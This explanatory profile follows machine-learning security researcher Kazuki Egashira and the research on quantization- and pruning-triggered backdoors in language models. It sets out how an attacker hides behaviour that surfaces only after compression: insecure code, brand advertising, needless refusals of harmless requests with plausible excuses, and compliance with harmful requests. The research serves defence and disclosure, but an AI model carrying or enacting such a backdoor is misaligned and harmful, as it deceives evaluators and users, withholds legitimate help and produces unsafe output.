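# Kazuki Egashira: from the University of Tokyo to ETH Zurich's SRI Lab

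## Who is Kazuki Egashira, and how did they get from Tokyo to Zurich?

Kazuki Egashira (江頭 和希) is a machine-learning security researcher and doctoral student at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, where they work in Martin Vechev's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab). They study large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, and what can go wrong when users compress these models to fit their own hardware. Egashira and their co-authors have shown that an attacker can publish a model that passes safety tests but misbehaves once a user compresses it.

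Egashira completed two degrees at the University of Tokyo before starting a doctorate at ETH Zurich. According to their profile page on the lab's ETH site, they began the doctorate in June 2025 with Vechev as adviser. They were still affiliated with ETH Zurich in October 2026, when *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) listed it as the institution of all five authors.

### Weights, compression and model hubs

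A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text to produce text or code. What it learns is stored as billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. Developers usually publish a model with each weight in a fairly precise format, often 16 or 32 binary digits (bits) long, and researchers call this version the full-precision model.

Storing weights in that much detail takes memory. The largest model that Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) has about seven billion weights. At 32 bits each, those weights fill roughly 28 gigabytes. At 8 bits they fill about 7, and at 4 bits about 3.5, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. Compression can also make a model answer faster, so companies that serve models to many customers have a reason to use it too.

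Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights to a small set of values. If only whole numbers are available, weights of 0.8 and 1.2 both become 1, and the original value can't be recovered from the compressed model alone. Two full-precision models can therefore differ in many weights and still have the same compressed version.

Real methods also scale the weights, because most weights are small fractions and rounding to whole numbers would turn them all into zero. The software first cuts the weights into blocks and finds the largest weight in each block, ignoring signs. It divides the whole block by that number, so that every weight lands between −1 and 1, and then moves each weight to the nearest entry on a fixed list of permitted values. To run the model, it multiplies each block by the number it was divided by. For example, suppose a block holds 0.8, 1.2 and −2.0, and the list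 runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. Dividing by 2 gives 0.4, 0.6 and −1. The first two both move to 0.5 and the third stays where it is. Multiplying by 2 then gives 1.0, 1.0 and −2.0, so 0.8 and 1.2 have again become the same number. Egashira and colleagues describe three widely used methods, LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, as following this recipe and differing only in the list of permitted values.

Those three are zero-shot quantization methods, which apply a fixed rounding rule and need no data apart from the weights. They take so little computing power that users can download a full-precision model and quantize it on their own machines. Other methods choose the rounded weights using a calibration dataset, a sample of text run through the model to check that the compressed version computes nearly the same things. This takes far more computing power, so one party usually quantizes the model once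 and distributes the result. A model compressed with a zero-shot method may exist only on the user's machine, where no one has tested it.

Pruning is the other common form of compression. It removes weights that seem unimportant, usually by setting them to zero. For example, pruning the half of the weights 0.8, 0.05, −1.2 and −0.02 with the smallest absolute values leaves 0.8, 0, −1.2 and 0. Popular methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT give every weight an importance score and remove those below a threshold. Zhan and colleagues found that these scores closely follow the weights' absolute values, so the example is fairly close to practice. Some methods remove whole blocks of the network at once. Pruning loses information much as rounding does, because a zero in the pruned model could have been any number small enough to fall below the threshold.

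Compressed models usually remain useful, and until 2024 most researchers studying LLM quantization measured only how much usefulness was lost. Egashira's work starts from the way people obtain models. Developers upload full-precision models to model hubs, which are websites where people publish and download models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, also keeps leaderboards that rank models by test scores and maintains a software library, Transformers, with built-in quantization. A user can pick a model for its scores, download it and compress it with a few lines of code, but the compressed weights they run are different from the ones that were tested.

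### Degrees and early research in Tokyo

Egashira studied at the University of Tokyo for six years, first for a bachelor's degree in Information and Communication Engineering (April 2019 to March 2023) and then for a master's in Information Science and Technology (April 2023 to March 2025).

Egashira's first recorded award was an Interactive Presentation Award at the 2023 Meeting on Image Recognition and Understanding (MIRU). MIRU is Japan's largest annual symposium on its subject, according to the MIRU2024 website. The 2023 meeting took place in Hamamatsu from 25 to 28 July, within four months of the start of Egashira's master's. Egashira's profile lists the award but not the title of the work, which was not found in any public record. The venue suggests research on images, which would fit the papers Egashira later wrote with colleagues in Tokyo.

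Four such papers appeared between October 2024 and July 2025. Most of them deal with multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text, and all four aim to measure what models can and cannot do. The earliest, *JMMMU* (Onohara, Miyai and colleagues, 2024), introduced a Japanese test of expert knowledge, and Egashira was one of five authors who contributed equally. The test has 1,320 questions, according to a news item from the University of Tokyo laboratory behind the project. They cover 24 subjects that depend little on culture, translated from an existing English test, and four new subjects that depend on it heavily. The translated questions matched the English ones item by item, so the team could attribute any drop in score to the language alone, and many models scored lower in Japanese. Some did well on the translated questions but badly on the Japanese cultural ones, which the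 team took as a sign of a shallow grasp of the language. The paper was published in April 2025 at NAACL, a leading conference on language processing.

Egashira was again an equal contributor on *MangaVQA and MangaLMM* (Baek, Egashira and colleagues, 2025), for which the team wrote 526 question-and-answer pairs about Japanese comics and trained a model to read such comics. Egashira was also third of twelve authors on *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a test for web-browsing agents, which are programs that use a language model to click and type their way through websites. The team spent more than 300 hours on its 532 deliberately tedious tasks, such as adding up the comments on forty forum posts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored at most 6.8% on WebChoreArena, down from 42.8% on the older test that it extends.

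The last of the four, *PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to safety research. It examines "unlearning", the attempt to make a trained model forget particular data, for instance because a person has asked for their details to be removed. Earlier tests for multimodal models had tried this only on facts that researchers had recently added to the model, and only once per model. *PULSE* also tests it on celebrities the model had learned about in its original training. The model lost at most about 10% of its general ability when it was made to forget recently added people, but more than 90% when it was made to forget the celebrities. When the researchers split a single request into five and ran them one after another, the model lost almost all of its general ability. The study used one model and three unlearning methods, so the figures may not hold for others. Like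 Egashira's security work, it tests a model under the conditions in which people will really use it.

Egashira's close working relationship with Kiyoharu Aizawa's group at the University of Tokyo is well documented, but no source found names Egashira as a member of the laboratory or identifies a master's supervisor. Aizawa, a professor there, co-authored all four papers. Two of them give a contact address at the web domain of the laboratory Aizawa shares with two colleagues, though both addresses belong to other authors. The laboratory's contact page, *所在地・連絡先*, places it in the graduate department of Information and Communication Engineering, which was also Egashira's department.

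### The ETH affiliation during the master's

Egashira is the first author of *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, which came out in May 2024, early in the second year of the Tokyo master's. The paper demonstrated the compression attack on language models. Its title page lists Egashira in the Department of Computer Science at ETH Zurich, with an ETH e-mail address and no mention of Tokyo. Egashira presented the work that year at a safety workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, and published it at NeurIPS, another major conference, before the Tokyo degree ended in March 2025.

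So Egashira had ties to both universities for part of the master's. An exchange semester, a research visit or a thesis project abroad would each explain the title page, but no source found shows which it was or gives dates for a stay. Egashira's own profile has no ETH entry earlier than June 2025. In 2024 the four co-authors used computer science department e-mail addresses, while Egashira used a general university one. By October 2026 Egashira also had a departmental address. The change is a small hint of a move from a temporary position to a regular one, though universities assign addresses for many administrative reasons.

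The University of Tokyo treated the Zurich paper as an achievement of its own student. In March 2025, its Graduate School of Information Science and Technology gave Egashira the Dean's Award for Academic Achievement. The university's *AY2024 Dean's Award Recipients* (2025) lists six recipients at master's level and six at doctoral level. The Japanese version, *令和６(2024)年度 研究科長賞受賞者* (2025), shows that each master's recipient came from a different department, so Egashira was the only master's recipient that year from Information and Communication Engineering.

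"Exploiting LLM Quantization" appears next to Egashira's name, with a Japanese translation, in the column for the title of the recommendation. It is therefore the work for which the department recommended Egashira. It may also have been the title of the master's thesis, but this is unclear from the list.

Egashira's profile also lists a 2025 "IE Special Award" from a Japanese domestic conference. It does not name the conference or the winning work, so the award cannot be linked to any particular piece of research.

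Egashira finished the master's in March 2025 and began the doctorate in June. The profile lists nothing for the two months between. The new adviser, Vechev, was the last author of the 2024 paper, so Egashira had already published with the group they joined. The Tokyo collaborations continued to produce papers, with *WebChoreArena* appearing in June and *PULSE* in July. Both list the University of Tokyo as Egashira's affiliation.

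## Who does Egashira work with at the SRI Lab?

The SRI Lab is a research group in ETH Zurich's computer science department. According to its home page, it studies how to make machine learning reliable, secure and trustworthy, with an emphasis on LLMs. Its members work on subjects including privacy, watermarks for AI-generated content, the use of LLMs in mathematics and programming, and AI regulation. Some look for faults in systems that people already use. In March 2026, for instance, the lab reported that when coding agents (programs that use an LLM to edit software) were given code that was already correct, they tried to "fix" it more than half of the time.

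The lab studied ordinary software before it moved into machine learning. The oldest items in SRI Lab's news archive, from 2012, mostly concern programming languages and program analysis. By 2019 the lab had also released ERAN, a tool for checking the robustness of neural networks. Its research has led to six companies, including DeepCode, which applied AI to programming, and Invariant Labs, which worked on the security of AI agents. Other firms have since bought both. SRI Lab's *Current Thesis Students and Interns* page, which also covers former members, lists several doctoral graduates as co-founders of these companies. Others became assistant professors in the United States and Israel.

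Martin Vechev leads the lab and advises Egashira's doctorate. Green Transition's short biography, *Prof. Martin Vechev*, describes Vechev as a full professor at ETH and a founder of INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria. Vechev has a first degree from Simon Fraser University in Canada and a doctorate from Cambridge, and worked at an IBM research centre in New York from 2007 to 2011. Vechev's research combines AI with the study of programming languages. By the spring of 2025, dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed at least 181 conference papers by Vechev.

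### Who signed which paper

Egashira's profile on ETH Zürich's lab site lists three papers on the compression attack. The first is *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, from 2024. Egashira, Staab and colleagues published the other two in 2025. *Mind the Gap* extended the attack to GGUF, a file format that many people use to run models on personal computers and that has its own family of quantization types. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* showed that pruning can set off hidden behaviour too.

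| Paper | Type of compression | Authors, in printed order |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploiting LLM Quantization* | Zero-shot quantization | Egashira, Vero, Staab, He, Vechev |
| *Mind the Gap* | GGUF quantization | Egashira, Staab, Vero, He, Vechev |
| *Fewer Weights, More Problems* | Pruning | Egashira, Staab, Gloaguen, Vero, Vechev |

Egashira is the first author of all three papers, and Mark Vero, Robin Staab and Vechev co-wrote all three. Jingxuan He co-wrote the two quantization papers, and Thibaud Gloaguen co-wrote the pruning paper. The title pages don't list individual contributions, and the order of names does not show who had an idea, wrote the code or ran the experiments.

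In 2024 all five authors listed ETH as their institution. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira listed both ETH and the University of Tokyo, and Jingxuan He listed both ETH and the University of California, Berkeley. In the pruning paper, from October 2025, the whole team again listed only ETH. The two papers Jingxuan He co-wrote both include an experiment on insecure code and the pruning paper does not, but nothing in the papers connects the two facts.

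### The co-authors and their own research

Mark Vero took a master's degree at ETH and stayed in the lab for a doctorate. SRI Lab's *thesis topics* page still listed Vero as a doctoral student in February 2026. Vero works on privacy and on the security of code written by LLMs. Vero and Jingxuan He shared first authorship of *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024), which introduced SafeCoder, a training method that raised the share of secure code from roughly 60% to roughly 90% in the paper's tests. Vero later co-authored *AutoBaxBuilder*, an ICML 2026 paper on building tests of code security.

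Robin Staab also came to the lab through ETH, after earning a bachelor's degree and then a master's there. The master's won the university's 2023 prize for the best master's degree in computer science. According to Staab's lab page, Staab started a doctorate under Vechev in July 2023, and so was a doctoral student when the first quantization paper appeared. The lab still listed Staab as a doctoral student in February 2026.

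Staab's best-known line of research is privacy. Much earlier work had studied whether LLMs memorise and repeat private text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found another danger, that an LLM can infer personal details about a writer, such as where they live, from ordinary text that never states them. Staab and Vero later co-wrote a paper on using this same ability to anonymise text.

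Jingxuan He began publishing with the lab in 2018 and earned a doctorate there under Vechev, winning an ETH Medal for the thesis. Jingxuan He was still at ETH when the 2024 quantization paper came out, but the SRI Lab's page now lists a postdoctoral post at Berkeley with Dawn Song, a computer security professor. The notice for *Security*, a talk Jingxuan He gave in Singapore in April 2026, confirms the post and describes two recent projects. CyberGym tests how well AI agents can find and reproduce security flaws, and BaxBench measures how often LLMs introduce flaws into the code they write.

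The paper from Jingxuan He's time at ETH that matters most for Egashira's work is *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023). It presented SVEN, a method for steering a code-writing model towards secure or insecure programs while keeping the programs functional. The method can make a model safer to use, but it also shows that an attacker could make a model write insecure code without making it noticeably worse at its job. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at CCS, a major computer security conference.

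Thibaud Gloaguen began a doctorate under Vechev in May 2025, a month before Egashira. According to Gloaguen's SRI Lab page, Gloaguen had previously done a master's in statistics at ETH and studied applied mathematics at the École Polytechnique in France. Gloaguen had also been a project intern in the lab.

Most of Gloaguen's papers deal with watermarks, statistical patterns that a developer hides in a model's output so that a detector can later recognise it. Someone who forges a watermark can make it seem that a model wrote text it didn't. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for telling forged watermarks from genuine ones. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen and Staab, 2026) introduces a watermark for a newer kind of language model, with a detector that recognised over 99% of the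 marked text.

Gloaguen had also worked on a problem much closer to Egashira's. The online bibliography *Thibaud Gloaguen* dates *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* to May 2025, five months before the pruning paper. Gloaguen's paper showed that fine-tuning, the further training a user gives a downloaded model, can also set off hidden behaviour. In the pruning paper, Egashira and colleagues group attacks triggered by quantization, fine-tuning and pruning into one family. In each, the attacker only has to publish a model that seems harmless, and the user's own changes then activate the harmful behaviour.

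### SafeCoder

LLMs learn to program from huge collections of public code, much of it insecure. Developers then usually apply instruction tuning, which trains the model further on example requests and good answers. This makes the model more helpful, but He and colleagues found that four leading instruction-tuned models still wrote secure code only about 60% of the time. They built SafeCoder to fix this during instruction tuning without making the model worse at other tasks.

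SafeCoder adds security examples to the ordinary training data. Each example contains a request and two programs that carry it out, one secure and one insecure. In one example, the request is for a function that creates a key for RSA, a common encryption method. The secure program makes a 2,048-bit key, and the insecure program is identical except that its key is 1,024 bits, which is too short to be safe.

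The training concentrates on the tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) that differ between the two programs. If the model gives a token probability *p*, the penalty for a token in the secure program is −log *p*, which shrinks as *p* rises. The penalty for a token in the insecure program is −log(1 − *p*), which shrinks as *p* falls. For example, if the model gives the insecure "1024" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 2.3, but it drops to about 0.1 if the probability falls to 0.1. Training changes the weights to reduce these penalties, so the model becomes more likely to write the secure version.

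To collect examples, the team searched more than 145 million recorded changes to public software projects for ones that repaired a security flaw. A keyword search and some simple filters cut these to about 150,000. The team then ran CodeQL, a program from the code-hosting company GitHub that checks code for security flaws without running it. They kept a change only if CodeQL found a flaw in the code before the change and none after. After further cleaning, 465 examples remained. The team then added the examples that Jingxuan He and Vechev had checked by hand for SVEN, which brought the total to 1,268.

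SafeCoder worked well on the kinds of flaw that its training covered. StarCoder-1B, a small code-writing model, produced secure code 62.9% of the time after ordinary instruction tuning and 92.1% with SafeCoder. Its score on HumanEval, which tests whether programs work, fell only from 20.4% to 19.4%. When the researchers left out the 465 new examples, the security figure fell to 74.1%. SafeCoder brought no consistent improvement on kinds of flaw that were missing from the training data, and StarCoder-1B did slightly worse on them, at 57.4% against 61.4% without SafeCoder. The method therefore seems to teach a model to avoid particular mistakes, with little sign that the model learns to write secure code in general.

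### How researchers measure code security

The percentages above come from a procedure that SafeCoder shares with earlier studies, including SVEN. Researchers write a set of programming tasks, each of which gives the model a chance to make one particular kind of mistake. SafeCoder's main evaluation had 60 tasks, 18 of them from SVEN. The model writes 100 programs for each task, and the researchers discard any that don't parse or compile. CodeQL then checks the rest for that task's kind of mistake. If 90 programs remain and CodeQL finds nothing wrong in 81, the code security rate for that task is 90%.

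A program can pass this check and still have a different kind of flaw, have one that CodeQL misses, or fail to do what the task asked. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* criticises research in this area over the last two problems. Most studies test security and correct functioning on separate sets of tasks, so they do not show how often a model writes code that is both secure and working. Earlier research also mostly used CodeQL alone to detect flaws.

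### From SafeCoder to the 2024 experiment

SafeCoder appeared in February 2024 with a warning that someone could misuse its techniques to train models to write unsafe code. Three months later, Egashira's first quantization paper demonstrated such a misuse, and three of SafeCoder's four authors were on the team. Egashira and colleagues reversed SafeCoder's training so that it favoured insecure programs, the behaviour they wanted to hide. They then used SafeCoder as intended to make the full-precision model write secure code. The attacked model's good security score could therefore attract users who were comparing models.

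The experiment also used data and a security test from the lab's earlier work. The secure and insecure programs were a subset of those Jingxuan He and Vechev had checked by hand for SVEN, limited to four kinds of flaw in Python code. The team measured security with SVEN's tasks for those four flaws and the same kind of automated check, and usefulness with separate tests.

The criticisms of this kind of measurement therefore also apply to the 2024 paper, but they weaken its result less than they would weaken a claim that a model is safe. The attack depends on a difference between two versions of one model, and the team scored both with the same check. For StarCoder-3b, the rate fell from 82.6% in full precision to 2.8% after quantization, a gap too large to be explained by occasional CodeQL errors. A more serious limit is that the test covered only the four kinds of flaw on which the team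 had trained the model, so the percentages do not measure the security of the model's code in general.

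## What did the 2024 paper on quantization show?

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira and four colleagues found that if a model's publisher is dishonest, a safety test of the published model may be very little help in predicting how it behaves after users compress it. One of their models wrote mostly secure code as published and almost entirely insecure code after quantization.

The paper's first version is dated 28 May 2024, and a revision followed that November. Egashira's SRI Lab profile lists the paper as an oral presentation at ICML's Next Generation of AI Safety workshop, while the conference's page lists it as a poster. The paper set the direction of Egashira's later research.

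### The threat

Egashira and colleagues imagine an attacker who alters an existing model and uploads the full-precision version to a model hub. The attacker cannot change the quantization software and does not know who will download the model or which quantization method they will use, so the attacker targets the methods built into popular libraries. Anyone who tests the model as published finds it normal, or perhaps unusually good. Quantizing the model triggers the hidden behaviour, with no special word or phrase needed in the prompt.

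This is possible because two different full-precision models can have the same compressed version. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues later proved in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) that two such full-precision models can behave differently, so testing a full-precision model cannot guarantee how its compressed version behaves.

Researchers had known about the danger for several years. Ma, Qiu and colleagues demonstrated it in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), using small image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as types of traffic sign. They compressed the classifiers with TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on phones and other small devices. The compressed classifiers put almost any picture containing a mark chosen by the attacker into the category the attacker wanted. Before compression,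 the mark had no effect and four leading detection methods found nothing wrong. Hong, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues studied several attacks of this kind in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), including one that made a model useless once compressed.

Egashira and colleagues describe their work as extending Ma's approach from classifiers to LLMs. An LLM can produce many kinds of harmful text, whereas a classifier can only pick the wrong category. People also share LLMs very widely through hubs, which gives an attacker an easy way to reach users.

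### What the team tested

The team attacked five models with one to seven billion weights. Three were versions of StarCoder, which writes code, and the other two were Phi-2 and Gemma-2b, small general-purpose models from Microsoft and Google. In the main experiments, each attacked model had to misbehave when quantized with any of three zero-shot methods: LLM.int8(), which stores weights in 8 bits, and NF4 and FP4, which store them in 4.

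The researchers tried to hide three kinds of behaviour: writing insecure code, advertising, with McDonald's as the example brand, and refusing harmless requests with a plausible excuse. For insecure code, they used SafeCoder and the lab's existing security tests. To measure advertising and refusals, they gave each model 1,500 ordinary instructions. They counted the answers that mentioned McDonald's and had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge which answers were refusals.

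A successful attack had to leave the full-precision model about as capable as the original while making the compressed version clearly misbehave. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred, in per cent. The last column gives the range across the three quantization methods.

| Behaviour | Model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
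| Secure code | StarCoder-1b | 64.1 | 79.8 | 23.5–26.6 |
| Secure code | StarCoder-3b | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8–7.2 |
| Secure code | StarCoder-7b | 78.1 | 77.1 | 12.7–19.3 |
| Secure code | Phi-2 | 78.2 | 98.0 | 17.9–22.2 |
| Brand mentions | Phi-2 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 35.7–45.3 |
| Brand mentions | Gemma-2b | 0 | 0.13 | 65.9–74.7 |
| Needless refusals | Phi-2 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 23.4–29.3 |
| Needless refusals | Gemma-2b | 0.20 | 0.73 | 25.9–39.1 |

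The attack worked in every case. In three of the four code experiments, the attacked model also looked safer than the original until someone compressed it.

Quantization alone does not explain these results. The original StarCoder-3b had a security rate of 70.5% in full precision and between 69.7% and 76.0% when quantized. The largest drop for any unattacked model was about 11 percentage points, for StarCoder-1b under FP4.

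General benchmark scores mostly changed little. StarCoder-3b's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 20.2% to 23.6% after the attack and was about 20% once the model was compressed. Gemma-2b's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 41.8% to about 36%. More than half of that drop also appeared when the team trained the original model on clean examples, so the extra training, not the hidden behaviour, caused much of it. A careful user might notice a drop of this size but would have little reason to suspect an attack.

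The team also attacked Phi-3-mini, a model that Microsoft had trained specifically for safety. McDonald's appeared in 0.27% of the attacked model's answers in full precision and in up to 72.3% after quantization. Egashira and colleagues concluded that safety training alone does not protect a model. But safety training mainly teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, and mentioning a restaurant is harmless, so this was a fairly easy test for the attack.

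In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) ran a harder test, using the 2024 attack on four newer models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion weights. The attacked models complied with none of the harmful test requests in full precision, but with 82% to 89% after quantization. The other two behaviours were weaker than in the original paper, with brand mentions in 16% to 38% of answers and needless refusals in 11% to 21%. Another group has therefore reproduced the effect, though its strength depends on the model and the behaviour.

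It also occurs in translation models. Dardini and colleagues attacked two of them, using computer-generated military messages in English and Ukrainian. The full-precision versions never confused friend and enemy in the tests, but one compressed version swapped them in up to 85% of cases. The researchers warn that computer-generated messages may be easier to corrupt than real ones.

### Random noise as a defence

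Ma and colleagues had found that adding a little random noise to the weights before compression could disable their attack. Egashira and colleagues tested this with 8-bit quantization on the version of Phi-2 they had trained to write insecure code. Without noise, the compressed model wrote secure code 18.5% of the time. Noise with a standard deviation (typical size) of 0.0001 raised this only to 32.6%. At 0.001, the rate reached 97.5%, and the model's HumanEval score was 47.8%, slightly better than the 43.6% without noise.

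At 0.01, the security rate was 98.8%, but the HumanEval score fell to 13.8%. The model could rarely write working programs, so its high security rate was of little use.

Noise probably works because the attack depends on many small rounding errors combining in a way the attacker has arranged. For example, a weight of 1.4 always becomes 1 when rounded to a whole number, so an attacker can plan for that error. If the user first adds a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, the weight becomes 2 about 40% of the time. Over many weights, the errors then tend to cancel out, and the compressed model behaves more like the full-precision one.

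The authors were cautious about recommending noise for general use. They had tested it on only one model, one behaviour and one quantization method, and although they had measured its effect on benchmarks, they did not know what else it might change. They called for thorough study before anyone built it into quantization software.

Later research supports that caution. In their GGUF paper, Egashira and colleagues found that the best amount of noise differed from model to model. Users can find the right amount by trial and error only if they know which misbehaviour to look for. Seo and colleagues found that noise of 0.001 cut the success rate of the 2024 attack to about 3% or less on all four of their models. Against a newer attack that Egashira co-wrote in 2026, the same noise only reduced the average success rate from 68% to 59%.

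Other groups have proposed more elaborate defences. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate how compression shifts the weights and correct for this before compressing the model. Seo and colleagues found that this defence stopped most 2024-style attacks but lowered MMLU scores by about 5 to 11 points. Their own method, ReQOR, compares the full-precision and compressed models on 50 harmless prompts and adds a small correction to the compressed one. It reduced the newer attack's success rate to between 0.3% and 7%, depending on the size of the correction. They have not tested ReQOR against an attacker who knows about it and tries to get round it.

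### Limits of the evidence

Egashira and colleagues did not have the computing power to test models with 70 billion weights, ten times the size of their largest, so the paper does not show whether the attack works as well on models that big. Limited computing resources also kept them from repeating the experiments often enough to calculate error bars, though they saw little variation. Gaps of 60 or 80 percentage points are unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences between models or quantization methods may be.

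The paper also left out quantization methods that use calibration data. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) later demonstrated an attack that works on two popular methods of this kind, GPTQ and AWQ, in *Widening the Gap*.

The researchers ran all the attacks in the laboratory and reported no case of a criminal using one. A real attacker would have to persuade people to download an altered model from an unfamiliar publisher. High benchmark scores could help, but the researchers did not test whether users would download one.

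### Advice to users, hubs and developers

Egashira and colleagues first advise users to test the compressed model before relying on it. This is the most direct remedy, because the hidden behaviour appears once the user has quantized the model. But users will find only the problems they test for, so someone who checks a model's code for security flaws will not discover that it also inserts advertisements. Users also need to test the exact version they plan to run, since Dardini and colleagues found that an attack designed for one quantization method only sometimes survived under another.

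Most people who download a model will not do this, so the authors also want hubs to check whether models misbehave after quantization. Hubs could run automated tests and ask developers to report how their models perform when quantized. According to the paper, popular hubs did no thorough testing of this kind in 2024.

Hugging Face does scan uploads for other dangers. As of July 2026, its *Hub documentation* listed scans for malware, exposed secrets such as passwords, and unsafe "pickle" files, which can run code when someone opens them. Its *Third-party scanner* page also describes outside scanners as protection against harmful code in model files. A model altered by Egashira's method need not contain any such code, because its files hold ordinary numbers and the danger is in what the model writes after compression.

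"Exploiting LLM Quantization" also suggests changes to training and to quantization itself. Developers could train models to have smaller weights, which seem to leave an attacker less room, though the evidence is thin and comes mainly from comparing Phi-2 with StarCoder-1b. Once researchers understand the side effects of a defence such as noise, quantization software could include it, which would protect people who don't know about the problem.

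### Was it right to publish the code?

The team released the code for its experiments but no attacked models. Egashira and colleagues wrote that they wanted to make users more careful and help other researchers study the problem. The same code could also save an attacker work. The attack takes little computing time. For a model with three billion weights, the insecure-code version took about three hours on a powerful server.

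Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell the manufacturer, wait for a repair and then publish. Ma and colleagues reported their attack to the teams behind Google's and Facebook's toolkits. Google's team replied that adjusting its software could not solve the problem, because the weakness comes from the general design of this kind of quantization. Waiting for a repair would therefore have achieved little. Ma and colleagues published their code too. The 2024 paper does not mention reporting the attack to Hugging Face or to the makers of the quantization software, although a hub could have started testing compressed models without waiting for a technical fix.

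Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that publication helps defenders in AI as often as it does in software security. They argue that its effect depends partly on whether a good defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the method anyway. Both points favour publishing Egashira's finding. The basic attack had been public since 2021, and users could partly protect themselves by testing compressed models, but only if they knew they needed to.

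The case for releasing the code is weaker, because a warning does not require a working attack. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), for example, researchers described how developers reuse models with known security problems but deliberately left out attack scripts. But a defence is hard to judge without an attack to test it on. By November 2026, Seo and colleagues had compared several defences against the 2024 attack and found weaknesses in most of them. Releasing the code probably made such work easier. Withholding it would have hindered skilled attackers only modestly, since they could have started from the paper and Ma's earlier code. It would have done more to stop less skilled attackers, and because of them the release remains a real risk while hubs do not test compressed models.

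## How has Egashira's research developed since 2024?

Since 2024, Egashira and their colleagues have extended the compression attack beyond the simple rounding methods they first studied, to GGUF in May 2025, to pruning that October, and in May 2026 to quantization methods that had resisted earlier attacks. Other groups have since built several defences. No source found shows a model hub or a maker of compression software starting to test compressed models for hidden behaviour.

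### GGUF and its more careful rounding

GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp and ollama, two popular programs for running language models on personal computers. Its simplest quantization families apply a fixed rule, like the methods in the 2024 paper. The most widely used family, the k-quants, adapts the rounding to each model's weights but needs no calibration data. According to Egashira and colleagues, people had shared more than 70,000 k-quant models on Hugging Face by 2025 and downloaded such models over 100 million times.

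A k-quant divides the weights into blocks of 16 or 32 and searches for the scale that gives each block the smallest error. Suppose a block contains 1.1, 2.2 and 3.0, and the permitted values are 0, 1, 2 and 3 times the scale. A fixed rule based on the largest weight would set the scale to 1, giving 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The squared errors add up to 0.05. With a scale of 1.04, the weights become 1.04, 2.08 and 3.12, and the total falls to about 0.03. Real k-quants also count errors in some weights more heavily than in others, and then round the scales to save space.

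This search was an obstacle to the 2024 attack, which relied on knowing exactly how each weight would be rounded. In a k-quant, changing one weight can shift the scale for the whole block. If the 2.2 in the example were 2.0, the best scale would drop to about 1.01, and the other two weights would get slightly different compressed values. Nobody had yet attacked a method like this, so users had some reason to hope that its complexity protected them.

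*Mind the Gap* tested that hope on the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and two smaller Qwen2.5 models. The team used nine k-quant types, which store weights in roughly 2 to 6 bits, and the same three behaviours as in 2024. In some experiments the attack targeted a single type, and in others it had to work under all nine. The table gives the Llama 3.1 results in per cent, with ranges across the types tested.

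| Behaviour | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Quantized, one type targeted | Quantized, all nine targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 71.5 | 99.7–100 | 13.5–20.0 | 11.3–44.4 |
| Needless refusals | 0.7 | 1.4–1.7 | 21.7–29.3 | 21.1–31.7 |
| Brand mentions | 0.1 | 0.6–0.9 | 48.5–86.9 | 23.9–85.9 |

The two Qwen models gave similar results. Choosing a more precise type did not help much. When the attack targeted one type, Llama wrote secure code 19.9% of the time at 2 bits and 19.0% at 6 bits. The attacked full-precision models scored within about half a point of the original on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, so no one would have noticed the attack from those scores.

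The team also tried a harder test than the restaurant advertising they had used on a safety-trained model in 2024. They attacked four small models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. In full precision, the attacked models complied with 0% to 15% of such requests, much like the originals. After 4-bit quantization, three complied with more than 90% and the fourth with 75%.

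The attack carried over only partly to two methods outside GGUF. A small Qwen model wrote secure code 13.0% of the time with HQQ, which needs no calibration data, and 42.6% of the time with GPTQ, which does. But the same model mentioned McDonald's in just over 1% of its answers under either method. In 2025, GPTQ users therefore still had some protection against this attack, depending on what the attacker wanted the model to do.

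Random noise worked about as well against the GGUF attack as it had against the earlier one. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model needed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to recover its original code security. For Llama, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 made the model noticeably less capable.

Egashira gave an oral presentation of the work at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, according to their ETH Zürich profile. The full paper appeared at ICML in July 2025.

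### Pruning as a trigger

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* examines whether pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, can also trigger hidden behaviour. This matters in practice because vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, lets users prune a downloaded model with any of three methods. Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Wanda also considers the strength of the signals reaching each weight, measured on calibration text. SparseGPT uses calibration text too, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes.

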